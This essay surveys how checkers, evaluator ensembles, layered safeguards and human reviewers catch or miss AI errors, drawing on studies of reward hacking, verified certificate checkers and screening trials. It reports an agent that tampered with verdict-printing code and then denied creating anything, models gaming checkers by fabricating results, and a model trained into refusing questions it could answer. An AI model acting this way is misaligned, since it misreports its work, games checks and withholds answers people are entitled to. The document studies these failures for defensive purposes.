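Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a proof about software describes a model of a program, and the program that runs may differ from the model. According to Lean's website, engineers working on Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for writing access rules, prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then use differential testing to compare the model with the production code. The proof covers every input to the model, but the engineers have checked that the production code matches the model only on the inputs they tried.

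Philipp's project tries to make all such remaining assumptions explicit. It deals with automated solvers, which many verification tools use to check whether any input could make a program violate its specification. Anyone can try an input that the solver finds, but if it reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect, and solvers have sometimes been wrong.

A solver's answer can be checked if the solver also supplies a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can follow. Suppose two yes-or-no values, *x* and *y*, must meet four conditions: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*". The certificate lists the steps that prove no values work. If *x* is false, the first condition makes *y* true, which breaks the second. If *x* is true, the third condition makes *y* true, which breaks the fourth. The checker doesn't have to search for this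 argument, so its program is small enough to prove correct.

AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A person stated what each program should do and reviewed the specifications, which the implementing agents were then not allowed to change. Most types of certificate have two separately written checkers. Each program also comes with a "trust manifest", a list of everything that users must still take on trust. Grouped by the three places where a proof can mislead, the main items are:

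| Where an error could remain | What users must still trust |
|---|---|
| The statement | The specifications, their copies in a second language, and the tools that prevent changes to them |
| The proof checker | The kernel of Isabelle, the system used for the main proofs |
| The running program | Compilers, code that reads input files, code that prints the verdict, and the first stages of translating programs for the solver |

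Philipp's team of agents found a problem with the last row. They deliberately altered the checkers to print the wrong verdict, and all six altered versions still passed formal verification, because the proofs covered the decision to accept or reject a certificate but not the code that reported it. After the agents extended the proofs to that code, all 23 altered versions in a larger set failed verification. The proofs still don't cover the few instructions that print the words, so those remain on the list.

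The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 programs. The programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's code the method could handle. The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

When Philipp tested the system with planted defects, the checkers rejected all five false certificates. But the tools around them let through 14 of 17 other defects, including changes to protected specifications and tests that checked nothing. After repairs, the tools stopped all 17, but the repairs had targeted those defects, so this is weak evidence that they would stop new ones. In an earlier trial, an agent told to attack the system altered the code that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing.

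The specifications were also hard to get right. One, which defines the meaning of an intermediate language, failed four of its six reviews, although the agents' own tool had reported complete success each time. Using two checkers doesn't protect against such a mistake, because the agents prove both correct against the same specification.

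## Training and searching against a checker

Developers measure a checker's false-accept rate, *f*, on whatever wrong answers they have. If they then train a model to pass the checker, the model writes different wrong answers, and the measured rate no longer applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer. A reward model can predict existing preferences well and still be unreliable on the unusual answers that training steers the model toward.

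In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, often eight. The checker scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It treats a wrong answer that passed exactly like a right one.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 79% are ordinary wrong answers, and 1% belong to a class of wrong answers that always pass. The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of ordinary wrong ones, which gives an overall *f* of 3.2%. After each round, the developers keep only the accepted answers and retrain the model to produce each kind as often as it occurs among them. After *n* rounds, the right answers, the class that always passes and the ordinary wrong answers are in the proportions

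0.2 × 0.9^n : 0.01 : 0.79 × 0.02^n

| Rounds | Right | Wrong, always passes | Other wrong | Answers accepted | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 21% | 3% |
| 1 | 87% | 5% | 8% | 84% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 90% | 97% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | practically 0% | 91% | 100% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% | practically 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 50 | 9% | 91% | practically 0% | 99% | 100% |

The first two rounds raise accuracy from 20% to 94%. But the checker, which stays the same throughout, rejects a tenth of the right answers. The wrong answers that always pass therefore grow by about 11% relative to the right ones in every round, and eventually make up most of the answers. The share of accepted answers keeps rising even as accuracy falls, so a developer who watches only that share sees steady progress.

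Random errors at the same rate would do almost no damage. If every wrong answer had a 3.2% chance of passing, wrong answers would make up 0.5% of the total after two rounds and almost none after five.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare training to natural selection, in which a kind of answer spreads if it earns more reward than average. They prove that when the checker's errors are random, the direction of learning depends only on whether the true-accept rate, *t*, exceeds *f*. If it does, accuracy rises towards 100%, and a smaller gap between the two rates only slows the rise. If *f* is larger, accuracy falls towards zero. In their experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs, accuracy moved in the predicted direction.

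Searching through many answers can exploit a checker without any training against it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) generated up to 2,048 short programs for each task and kept the highest-scoring one. When the score came from running the programs, the true quality of the chosen program rose steadily to 0.83 out of 1. When a learned checker scored programs using only their length and which operations they contained, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the checker's score kept rising. With a larger set of possible programs, true quality under the learned checker levelled off instead of falling.

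A simple model helps explain the difference. Suppose scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Quality then equals *r* times the score plus a remainder that averages zero at every score. The chosen answer's expected quality is therefore *r* times what a perfect checker would achieve, and it keeps rising as the search grows. For quality to fall, the checker's errors must be concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

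The search can also be over prompts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that optimizing a prompt against a flawed reward generally increased reward hacking (scoring high without doing the task) and lowered the true reward.

### Which loopholes a model finds

A loophole in the checker affects training only if the model sometimes produces answers that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore multiplies how often a model produced each of 14 faulty patterns by how often the checker accepted it. A pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the checker accepts 30% of the time earns 6 rewards per 1,000 answers, while one written 0.1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns 0.9.

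In all 12 main training runs where a loophole took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest product. That loophole was the one the checker accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs. However, the small model Lyu and colleagues used hardly ever produced the patterns naturally, so they had to add them to its earlier training data. Larger models may find loopholes that no one listed in advance.

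Models learned to exploit loopholes only on hard prompts. When one answer in a group of eight passes, the usual formula reinforces it 4.6 times as strongly as it reinforces each passing answer when six pass. On a problem the model can't solve, the only passing answer may be a cheat. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes programs for graphics chips, suggests this may be why smaller models kept copying the reference program instead of writing a faster one. A stronger model still found shortcuts, so the team also made the checks stricter.

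### Errors that training tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in training and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the format.

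Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of eight answers. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 point on average, although at 20% the statistical uncertainty allows a loss of nearly 3 points. Reversing a group's results also reverses its effect on the model. With 20% of groups reversed, the average effect is therefore still in the right direction, with 80% − 20% = 60% of its normal strength.

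Individual errors lowered scores more. Reversing 10% of the results for single answers or single tests reduced scores by about 3 to 5 points, though Plesner and colleagues ran each of these experiments only once or twice. They also drew new errors each time a prompt recurred, so no error persisted for the model to learn.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate reward errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions.

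Real checkers' errors cluster within a prompt more than independent errors would. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all from one small model. The correlation between the checker's errors on answers to the same prompt was 0.53. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the eight answers give as much information about the checker's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent answers.

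One likely reason is that answers to the same prompt tend to have the same form. The errors clustered strongly for answers containing square roots or intervals and hardly at all for answers with units. Differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the correlation, and Xin did not train a model to see how the clustering affects training. The effect need not be severe, because if a checker rejects all eight answers to a prompt because it can't parse square roots, they all get the same reward and the model simply learns nothing from that prompt.

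### Errors that training amplifies

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used checkers with known faults to train models to add and subtract decimals. Faults that made a checker reject correct answers mostly slowed learning. When one checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Faults that made a checker accept wrong answers were more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, *f* rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the model stopped improving. Two other checkers accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

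The models' answers explain this difference. When "Certainly" triggered the fault, the model began its answer with that word and usually still did the arithmetic, but when "python" triggered it, the model wrote code and made up the result. Training is therefore more likely to collapse when the behaviour that triggers the fault also makes answers worse.

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the checker's initial error rate, *f*, but led to worse results, probably because the reward pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

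A systematic error in the checker can also be harmless if the model can't learn to produce the wrong answers it accepts. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's review, weak tests raised the training score by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 training steps.

A checker that rejects right answers can do lasting damage when the model has an easy alternative. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former states' capitals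 that it could answer before. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it got 94% of those refused questions right, so it still knew most of the capitals.

In a separate test, Yue and Vance changed only the twelve verdicts, from all accepted to all rejected. The share of questions about these capitals that the model refused rose from 5% to 90%. A model can stop using a format that a checker rejects, as the Qwen model did with English, but it can't change the subject of a question, so refusing earned the highest reward. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss, because models trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many questions, spread over other subjects.

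### When several evaluators help

Using several evaluators makes it harder to exploit the faults of any one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this helps by splitting each evaluator's error into a part that all evaluators share and a part of its own. If these parts are independent and have variances *S* and *V*, then for *n* evaluators

Variance of the average score's error = S + V / n

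Average disagreement = V × (n − 1) / n

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. It doesn't include *S*, so comparing the evaluators with each other doesn't reveal an error they share. The same was true of the models that simulated survey respondents.

Suppose *S* and *V* are both 0.5. Averaging four evaluators reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.625, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505. High disagreement can therefore be a good sign if it comes from separate errors that averaging will mostly cancel.

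Afrin and Shihab then consider a system that generates *K* answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Apart from any constant error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

√(2v ln K)

For normally distributed errors, *v* is the variance of the average score's error. In the example, the limit for 32 answers is 2.6 with one evaluator, 2.1 with four and 1.9 with an unlimited number. With four evaluators and 1,000 answers, it rises to 2.9. On average, the chosen answer falls short of the best available one by at most twice this limit.

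The guarantee requires very large errors to be rare. It also requires either that the answers come from a fixed source or that the errors stay within the same limits while the search adapts to earlier scores. It does not cover training in which the model and its evaluators' errors change together, as in the first example.

Afrin and Shihab also tested a panel of five real evaluators on 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 answers from a very small model. About 37% of the problems had a right answer among the 32. The panel chose a right answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with an average of 7.2% for single evaluators, and it overstated quality less. More elaborate ways of weighting the evaluators did not reliably beat a plain average. A version of the guarantee that replaces assumptions about rare errors with measurements was too loose to be useful. They estimate that it would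 need about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they had 80.

Two research groups, led by Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein, had reached a similar conclusion about reward models in 2023. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduced exploitation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training, but errors that all members shared remained. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased evaluators, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but notes that this does not hold for mistakes the evaluators share.

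More recent experiments show that models can adapt to those shared mistakes during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made training smoother, but accuracy on school mathematics problems eventually fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers about former states. The two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known before training.

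A separate evaluator used only for the final test may also miss the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against one judge learned to write misleading answers that other judges also scored highly on common benchmarks. Deliberately chosen inputs can also make different models fail together.

### Measuring errors again during training

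Training changes which of the checker's errors matter, so developers need to keep collecting correct verdicts during training. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments, training against a fixed reward model reduced the true reward by 90%. When they kept updating the reward model with true results for about 10% of the outputs, the final true reward was six times as high as with the fixed model.

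Egashira and colleagues alternated faulty checkers with a correct one. Using the correct checker once every ten steps mostly prevented models from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing whatever triggered the fault. They learned to combine it with correct answers, which satisfied both checkers.

A guarantee about a checker's errors also needs to be renewed when the model's outputs or the checker change. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires new evidence after each such change and trains only on verdicts it can show are reliable enough. In one test with a target of at most 8% harmful updates, the system used 41% of the possible updates, and 7.0% of those pushed the model in the wrong direction. Choosing the same number of updates at random would have given about 9.6%.

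## Several safeguards in layers, and people as reviewers

A model that learns to fool one checker may not fool a different kind of safeguard. Developers therefore combine different kinds of safeguards so that each has its own chance to stop a failure. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear plants, for example, need reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and emergency plans. People often compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

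The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that the British government commissioned, applies this picture to AI. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and track problems after release, so that one layer can compensate for flaws in another. IISD, a policy institute, reports that the review recommends such layering. In a report on catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic lists several layers of its own, including automatic monitoring of its internal use of Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and ways for outside users to report problems.

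People usually justify layers by multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures overlap completely, they all fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

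### Conditions that defeat several techniques

Dung and Mai, whose paper appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, asked how far this overlap affects techniques for making AI systems safe. They chose seven:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model, in the hope that the student will do better than its teacher.
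- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, and alters it.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

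They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Their table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
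| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

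The table marks three more combinations as unclear. The paper's text also differs from the table in places. It describes iterated amplification as possibly vulnerable to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI as vulnerable to extreme abilities. If these cases are counted, faked good behaviour and extreme abilities could each defeat five of the seven techniques.

The three techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Apart from the resources debate would need, which are unclear, the only condition in the table that could make both fail is safe behaviour not carrying over to new situations. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work well together in a leading model.

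Dung and Mai based these judgments on each technique's design and on published results. For example, they ruled out collusion for human feedback because the ratings come from people. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory. A mark in the table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. The table doesn't give the size of that chance or the probability that the condition will arise, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail under different conditions from the training methods.

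### What a partly independent layer adds

Safeguards don't have to be fully independent to be worth having. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. One dangerous output in twenty is well disguised, and each safeguard misses 80% of those. To give the same overall rate, each must miss about 6.3% of the rest. If they err independently within each group, all three miss

5% × 0.8³ + 95% × 0.063³ = 2.6%

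of dangerous outputs. That is 26 times the 0.1% that multiplying the overall rates would predict, but it is still only about a quarter of what one safeguard misses.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower the figure only to 2.0%. A cruder safeguard that misses 40% of all dangerous outputs, disguised or not, would lower it to 1.0%. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often.

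The benefit shrinks when someone is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards. An attacker who sends only disguised requests gets past all three 51% of the time. A joint failure rate measured on ordinary misuse can therefore greatly underestimate how often a determined attacker succeeds.

### How well people judge AI advice

The last layer is often a person, who has a true-accept rate and a false-accept rate like any other verifier. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected. They accepted 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. Because these rates are close, acceptance was weak evidence that the advice was right. Of the advice that participants accepted, 78%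 was right, compared with 75% of all the advice. More elaborate displays of the advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

In other settings, people trust wrong advice too readily. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and in the first experiment they did so for 36% of questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled.

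Financial incentives made people with access to AI only slightly more willing to decline a question. When participants gained money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones, with a reminder before each question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same rules. The experiments don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. But they point to a problem for layered systems, where a reviewer's "I don't know" may be the only thing that sends a doubtful case to someone else.

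Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI advisers that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers with a record of being wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the usually right advisers persuaded them 38% of the time and the usually wrong ones 48%, so people had not learned which advisers to trust. Code reviewers often lack this feedback, because it may take months to discover a bug that everyone missed.

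People and models can also find the same questions hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority of people on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Both were therefore wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with 16% if their errors had been independent.

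A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have been right about 78% of the time. The best real rule, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On a set of questions where the model was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers, and they did not become significantly better at the questions the model got wrong.

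Experts who can consult the original evidence may do much better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which cardiologists supervised a medical language model, AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually noticed such hallucinations when supervising the model, and the combination of cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% figure depends on the cardiologists' judgment, so it leaves out any invented details they failed to recognise.

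### Seeing the AI's answer first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion tends to move towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images, both on their own and with AI advice. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41, so an AI estimate 20 points higher was associated with a final estimate about 8 points higher. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, and the same difference was associated with a final estimate nearly 10 points higher. The experts moved towards the AI's advice whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse.

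These weights show how advice can make an expert more accurate but less independent of the AI. Suppose the expert's initial error and the AI's error are independent and equally large, and the expert's final estimate depends only on the two original estimates. Combining them then reduces the typical error by about 30%, but the error in the final estimate has a correlation of 0.58 with the AI's error, or 0.69 under time pressure. A hospital that counted the AI and the advised expert as two separate opinions would count part of the AI's error twice.

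The order of information matters in other settings too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when the summaries came before the customers' reviews. The order did not change how much the customers' reviews influenced the ratings.

One remedy is to collect the person's judgment before revealing the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but saves the second person's time when the first two agree. They compared the procedure with showing people the AI's advice, using over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate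 in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time after seeing the AI's advice, but the independent second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgments were therefore right about 12 percentage points less often than advised people in these cases.

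The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. They may not when a system's main purpose is to catch rare and dangerous AI mistakes. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and it does badly when people are little better than chance.

### When more layers change behaviour

Adding a layer can also affect the layers already there. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure by introducing shared faults and by encouraging people to leave the work to others or take greater risks.

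Sagan used aircraft engines to explain shared faults, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine is a backup, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine failed on 1% of flights, far more often than real ones do, a plane would be lost on 1.0% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Adding guards poses a similar risk, since each new one might secretly help the attackers.

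People may also work less carefully when they know others will check the same thing. Sagan's example started with one guard who was 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on this assumption. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, first under Sagan's assumption and then if each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness to 85% or 95% of its previous level.

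| Guards | Lose 15 points | Keep 85% | Keep 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does harm, and six guards are useless. In the last column, every added guard helps. Bunn pointed out that there was no public data to decide between these curves. He added that more guards could make each one more effective, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Such exercises may underestimate shirking, though, because the guards know they are being tested. The same would apply to code reviewers who knew which changes contained planted bugs.

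More than a hundred people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. One accident can't establish this, since the reviewers may all have lacked the information they needed. Norman also adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door.

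Sagan's example of greater risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Two rubber rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rings. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold affected both rings, and the backup failed along with the first. In Sagan's account, the backup had also helped persuade people to launch, though other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's gradual acceptance of known risks.

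Critics, including Yellman (2006) in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasized the dangers of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, shared faults could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not make them counterproductive, but it left the system more exposed to shared faults. The simulation shows what follows from assumptions about these effects, but it doesn't measure how strong they are at real sites.

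### A trial of people and AI together

These effects make it hard to predict how well a person and an AI will work together. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening avoided this problem by testing radiologists and AI together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI program first rated each scan's risk. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The program also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

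The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
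| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the detection rates and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The first two rows give the sensitivity. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, or 80.5%.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain that difference. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Even if the AI arrangement were only as good as the standard one, it would take far less work.

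Separate accuracy figures could not have shown this. Suppose an AI program finds 75% of cancers, a radiologist finds 70%, and doctors follow up whenever either one flags a scan. Together they might find anything from 75% to 100% of cancers, depending on how many they both miss. The separate figures also leave out how the two affect each other. A radiologist may look less carefully at a scan that the program rates as low risk, or may notice a tumour only because the program pointed to it. The trial's results include all these effects.

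The follow-up matters just as much, because it can reveal tumours that the AI and the radiologist both missed. Any such tumour diagnosed later counted as a failure of the whole arrangement. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, so a difference in these failures is good evidence about the arrangement rather than the women in each group.

In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, so their judgments were independent of the AI's. Replacing one of two radiologists with the AI found about 4% more cancers, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. Both ways of combining people and AI worked in practice, although neither trial compared them directly.

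## Measuring shared failure, with and without correct answers

The Swedish trials could count tumours that the radiologists and the AI both missed, because such tumours were usually found later. Developers can count shared failures in any group of components if they have inputs with known correct answers. They run every component on the same inputs and record which components fail on each input.

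### One table of failures

Suppose three components, A, B and C, answer 1,000 questions with these results:

| Components that were wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 805 |
| Only A | 40 |
| Only B | 40 |
| Only C | 40 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 15 |
| B and C | 15 |
| All three | 30 |

Each component is wrong on 40 + 15 + 15 + 30 = 100 questions, or 10%. Each pair is wrong together on 15 + 30 = 45 questions, or 4.5%, compared with 1% for independent errors. The error correlation is therefore (4.5% − 1%) / 9% = 0.39, and the effective number of votes is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 1.7. The all-wrong rate *w* is 3%, 30 times the rate for independent errors. A majority vote is wrong on 45 + 30 = 75 questions, or 7.5%. Three components that are each 90% accurate could have any *w* from 0% to 10%, so *w* can't be determined from their accuracy alone.

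In larger panels, an average correlation can hide big differences between pairs. Among the 36 pairs in Kohli's panel of nine judges, the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The formula for the effective number of votes assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so Kohli checked it with a method that doesn't, dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is 1 if the judges' errors are uncorrelated and 9 if all nine make identical errors. For this panel it was 4.17, which gives 2.16 votes, almost the same as the 2.18 from the formula.

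The same table can help explain the overlap. Kohli grouped the questions by how much human readers disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps each judge's error rate and its tendency to fail on questions that divide people, but breaks any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of the overlap came from something other than the difficulty that makes people disagree.

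The components' full outputs are worth keeping as well as their marks, because the marking may turn out to be wrong. Chen's first marking program took the first letter it found as a model's choice, so it misjudged models that wrote long answers. Correcting this changed the measured accuracy of one model, Llama-4-Maverick, by 26 percentage points. Chen had saved the outputs, so marking them again required no new calls to the models.

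Developers should also count *w* directly instead of calculating it from correlations. As explained earlier, pairwise correlations do not determine *w*, and the calculation is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary error correlation, 0.53, in a formula that requires the correlation between hidden scores, 0.78. That version predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 0.16% of problems, while the corrected version predicted 2.1%.

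### How precise the count is

In Chen's data, all the models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Another 330 problems of the same kind might give 10 such cases or 25, so the count is compatible with a range of values of *w*. The exact binomial limits of that range are 3.0% and 8.1%. If *w* were 3.0%, 17 or more cases would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.1%, 17 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

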